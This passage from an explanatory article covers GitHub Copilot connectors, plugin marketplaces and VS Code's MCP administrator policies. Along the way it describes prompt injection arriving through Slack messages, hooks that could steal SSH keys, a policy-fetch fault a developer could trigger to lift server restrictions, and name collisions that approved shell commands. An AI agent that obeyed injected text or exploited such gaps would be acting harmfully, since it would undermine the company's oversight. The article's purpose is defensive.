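The sign-in method isn't given in the notes, but it is probably OAuth, which GitHub (2025) already used for an MCP server it hosts. With OAuth, the developer types their password only on Slack's page. Slack returns a one-time code, which the connector exchanges for an access token. GitHub's earlier server also uses an OAuth extension called PKCE. The program that starts the sign-in generates a secret, sends a scrambled version with its first request, and must send the original to get the token. Someone who intercepts the code can't exchange it for a token without the secret.

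GitHub handles authentication for connectors, according to Microsoft's *Add and use MCP servers in VS Code*. A developer can connect Slack once and use it from other Copilot clients under the same account, which implies that GitHub, rather than the developer's laptop, stores the Slack token. For servers that developers set up themselves, VS Code keeps the client secrets in its secret storage, a change that GitHub (2026) listed among the June releases.

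Once Slack is connected, the developer types "find what we decided about coupons in Slack and update the discount function". The model calls a Slack tool with search terms, the connector uses the token to query Slack, and the harness adds the matching messages to the conversation. From then on, the messages go to whichever company runs the chosen model.

The tools use the developer's own permissions. If the developer approved access to private channels, the agent may be able to read them, and a private remark could end up in a commit message that the whole company can see. Slack messages are also written by other people, so they can contain prompt injections, just as web pages can.

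It isn't entirely clear who runs the server that answers a connector's tool calls. Microsoft calls connectors "GitHub-managed", while oaoage's *GitHub Copilot* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of GitHub's changelog, describes them as MCP servers that GitHub has checked. The second description would also fit a server that Slack runs itself. A company with rules about where its Slack messages may go would need to know this before using the Slack connector.

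Connectors work only with the Copilot harness, so a developer who prefers Claude Code or Codex has to set up an MCP server for Slack separately.

On December 3, GitHub added 17 connectors to the 30 or more it already had, according to oaoage. The new ones include Trello, which holds task lists, and Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts. Some require extra setup. Azure DevOps requires a Microsoft Entra ID account, and Cypress, a testing service, requires the customer's Cypress administrator to turn on the integration.

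A service without a connector can still offer an ordinary MCP server. According to Microsoft's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, the same server can work in VS Code, Copilot CLI and the desktop app, and its maker doesn't need to build on the Copilot SDK. The shop would use an MCP server for its own issue tracker.

### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

The "Browse" page is also the front page of the customization marketplace. It combines listings from GitHub's feed with plugins from any marketplaces the developer or their company has added. A marketplace can be an ordinary GitHub repository, so anyone can create one, including a company that wants one for its own staff.

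The listings include skills, MCP servers and plugins. A skill is a folder with an instruction file called `SKILL.md` and, optionally, scripts and other resources. An MCP server supplies tools. A plugin packages such add-ons together, and VS Code has supported plugins since version 1.110, which GitHub (2026) described in March. A plugin for online shops might contain a skill for testing a checkout page, an MCP server for a payment company's test system, and a hook that tidies the code after each edit.

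In August, Agent Plugins 1.0 became generally available in VS Code, Copilot CLI, the Copilot SDK and the Copilot app. GitHub says developers can build a plugin once and use it across compatible tools, which would save them from maintaining a version for each product. A harmful plugin can also reach more products this way without extra work.

The desktop app got a similar page that month. Its "Customize" tab, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on August 25, lists featured add-ons and trending MCP servers. VS Code's page has a section called "Editor's picks". These lists help people find add-ons, but popularity is weak evidence of safety. Microsoft's announcement of the VS Code marketplace doesn't describe any security review that a listing must pass.

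Authors can also put an "Install in VS Code" button in their project's README, the page that introduces a repository. The button opens a link of this form:

`vscode://chat-plugin/install?source=owner/repo&plugin=plugin-name`

The first part of the link opens VS Code. `source` specifies the GitHub repository that serves as the marketplace, and `plugin` specifies the item to install from it. After the user confirms, VS Code adds the marketplace and installs the plugin. The link requires a Copilot harness session, and VS Code prompts the user before creating one.

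A plugin's hooks and local MCP servers can run harmful code on the developer's machine even if the model does nothing harmful. Microsoft tells people to install plugins only from sources they trust. A hook that claims to tidy code could also copy the developer's SSH keys, and the confirmation prompt wouldn't reveal this because it asks for approval to install the plugin without checking its code.

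Skills can include scripts and tell the agent to run them, so they can be riskier than their mostly text contents suggest. In a post reproduced in Releasebot's GitHub notes, GitHub advises developers to inspect a skill's supporting files before adding it to a project. For MCP servers, Microsoft recommends checking the publisher, the launch command or address, and the access the server requests. Microsoft's *Extending agents with MCP servers* adds that developers should test a tool call after installation, since a server can appear installed without working.

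Microsoft has also made it harder for an agent to install software by itself. The Local harness no longer has a tool for installing extensions, so an agent that creates a project there lists the extensions it needs in a file, and the developer decides which to install. Copilot CLI has its own extensions, and since a November 26 update it prompts the user before launching each one when a session starts in Autopilot.

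### What an administrator has to turn on

The "Editor preview features" policy controls both connectors and GitHub's marketplace feed of add-ons. An administrator who enables it to let staff read Slack discussions through a connector also enables the feed, unless another setting blocks it.

Until July 2025, the "Editor preview features" policy also controlled MCP in VS Code. When MCP left preview in version 1.102, GitHub moved it to a separate policy, "MCP servers in Copilot", according to GitHub's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) support in VS Code is generally available* (2025). That policy is off by default. Connectors are MCP servers and follow an organization's MCP restrictions, so a company may have to change both policies before anyone can connect Slack. Some services also require approval from their own administrator.

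The MCP policy covers only people who get Copilot through an organization's Business or Enterprise subscription, according to GitHub's documentation. It doesn't apply to a contractor who pays for their own Copilot Pro plan, even while they work on the organization's code. The organization would probably have to manage settings on the contractor's computer or limit what the contractor can access.

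GitHub's Universe list also includes stronger plugin and marketplace controls, which build on settings that companies already had. With `enabledPlugins`, an administrator can require a plugin for everyone:

`"enabledPlugins": { "my-plugin@my-marketplace": true }`

In VS Code 1.145, Microsoft disabled the "Uninstall" button for required plugins and added an explanation. Previously, the uninstall always failed and the button changed to "Retry Uninstall", which also failed.

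A required plugin can make agents safer, because its hooks can block a command before it runs. The shop could require a plugin whose hook rejects any command that mentions the live database. But a required plugin is also an attractive target. If someone breaks into the plugin's repository and changes the hook, the new code could reach every developer in the company, and none of them could uninstall it.

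Plugins can also be missing when a company expects them. Since November 26, Copilot CLI has started without plugins if it can't read its configuration file, so that a damaged file doesn't lock the developer out. The note on the change doesn't mention required plugins. A company that relies on one for protection can test this by damaging a test copy of the file and checking whether the plugin's hook still runs.

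### A company that approves one MCP server

Suppose the shop has written an MCP server for its issue tracker. Its Copilot policy limits developers to servers in the company's registry, a catalog of MCP servers. The registry has a dozen entries, but the tracker isn't one of them. The administrator approves it by adding this line to the company's managed settings:

`"allowedMcpServers": [{ "serverUrl": "https://tracker.example.com/mcp" }]`

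In version 1.144, the tracker still wouldn't have run, because VS Code required every server to be in the registry even if the allowlist approved it. The shop would have had to publish its internal tool there first. In version 1.145, Microsoft gave the allowlist precedence. The table applies to companies that have both an allowlist and the registry restriction.

| Server | Version 1.144 | Version 1.145 |
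|---|---|---|
| On the allowlist and in the registry | Can run | Can run |
| On the allowlist only | Can't run | Can run |
| In the registry only | Probably can't run | Can't run |
| On the company's list of denied servers | Can't run | Can't run |

In the third row, the one-line list blocks the dozen servers already in use, which could surprise the shop if the administrator only meant to add the tracker. To keep those servers, the administrator has to list them too.

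The second row matters for companies with older allowlists. Before the update, an entry for a server that was no longer in the registry had no effect. After the update, that server can run again, so administrators should reread the whole list.

If the company's list is empty (`[]`), VS Code blocks every server. If an administrator removes the setting altogether, VS Code goes back to the registry restriction, and all twelve registry servers can run. Developers can't get around the company's list by adding servers to their own, and an administrator can still turn off MCP completely.

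Administrators can identify a server by its address, its launch command or its name. Microsoft recommends the first two, because the server's author chooses the name. If an administrator approved any server called "tracker", a stranger could publish a malicious one under that name.

Approving a server by its launch command also has a weakness. Microsoft's example approves `node` running `approved-server.js`. The rule contains no fingerprint of the file, so it would presumably still match if someone replaced the contents. A company using such a rule should keep the file in a folder that developers' agents can't edit.

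### The Agent Host exception

The change in 1.145 applies only to MCP servers that VS Code itself starts, not to those the Agent Host manages. This is a large exception, because the Copilot harness runs on the Agent Host and is the default for new sessions. A company could test the tracker successfully in a Local session and then find that it behaves differently in the sessions most of its developers use.

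The notes don't explain the exception. The most likely reason is that the editor and the Agent Host are separate programs, each with its own code for starting servers, and Microsoft changed only the editor's code.

Servers on the Agent Host still have restrictions despite the exception. Connectors need the Copilot harness, and the company's MCP rules still apply to them. When GitHub added the 17 connectors in December, companies whose allowlists name each connector had to add the new ones, according to oaoage, while lists with a wildcard needed no change. It is unclear which takes precedence on the Agent Host when the allowlist and the registry conflict.

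The shop can find out with two harmless servers, one on the allowlist but not in the registry, and one in the registry but not on the allowlist. It should try both in a Copilot session and a Local session, and repeat the test on any remote machine where agents run.

### A failed update that removed a restriction

Version 1.145 also fixed a fault in the registry restriction. VS Code regularly fetches the organization's current policy from GitHub. Before the fix, if a request failed, for example because of a network error or too many requests, VS Code dropped the restriction until the next successful request.

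A developer at the shop could have encountered this fault on a train. VS Code receives the policy at 9:00 and blocks an unapproved server. At 10:00 the connection drops during the next check, and VS Code lifts the block. When the signal returns a few minutes later, the developer can start the server if VS Code hasn't yet repeated the check. A developer who understood the fault might also have been able to cause it on purpose by blocking only the policy request.

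VS Code now keeps the last policy it received and removes the restriction only when GitHub reports that no registry applies. This is the safer choice, but if an administrator removes a dangerous server from the registry while a developer's policy requests are failing, that developer's computer keeps following the old policy. A newly installed copy of VS Code has no earlier policy to keep, and the release notes don't cover what happens if its first request fails.

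Microsoft doesn't say how long the fault existed or how many organizations it affected. A company that relied on the registry restriction before November could check its developers' computers for MCP servers it never approved.

### Which risks the controls reduce

Microsoft's warning about plugins comes with no figures on how many are malicious, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose one plugin in 500 is harmful, and 40 developers each install ten plugins, all different. The chance that at least one of the 400 is harmful is:

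`1 − (1 − 1/500)^400 ≈ 0.55`

If the company instead chooses ten plugins for everyone, the chance of installing a harmful one falls to about 2%. But a harmful plugin would then reach all 40 developers, so the average number of harmful installations is 0.8 in both cases. The shared list is safer mainly because someone can read the code of ten plugins before approving them, whereas nobody would read the code of 400.

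That review covers the plugins only as they were on the day of the review. If an author later sells a popular plugin or loses control of its account, the next update may be harmful. For ordinary VS Code extensions, GitHub's June list includes a two-hour delay before automatic updates. The delay gives the publisher or Microsoft time to withdraw a bad version, but it helps only if somebody notices the problem within those two hours.

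An approved MCP server can change in a similar way. An allowlist entry with a web address approves whatever software runs at that address, including later versions. Since version 1.145, MCP apps, which are interactive panels supplied by MCP servers, have also been able to register new tools during a conversation. A server may therefore offer different tools from the ones an administrator checked before approving it.

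Copilot CLI has also had problems with server names. Until the November 26 update, if an MCP server had the same name as a built-in permission type, a developer who approved all of the server's tools for a session could also be approving some of Copilot's built-in actions, such as shell commands. Because authors choose their servers' names, an attacker could have picked a matching one deliberately. Releasebot's copy of the notes doesn't mention any attack that used the fault, or whether it affected VS Code, whose default harness is built on the same SDK. The update also fixed a smaller problem, in which the command for disabling a server could fail if the name was capitalized differently.

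Allowlists and marketplace controls also do little about hostile text in an approved service. If a customer can post in a Slack channel that the shop shares with its suppliers, the connector will deliver that customer's message to the agent along with everyone else's. The shop can reduce the damage by leaving shared channels out of the access it grants, if Slack's authorization page allows this, or by connecting Slack only in sessions where the agent cannot send anything out.
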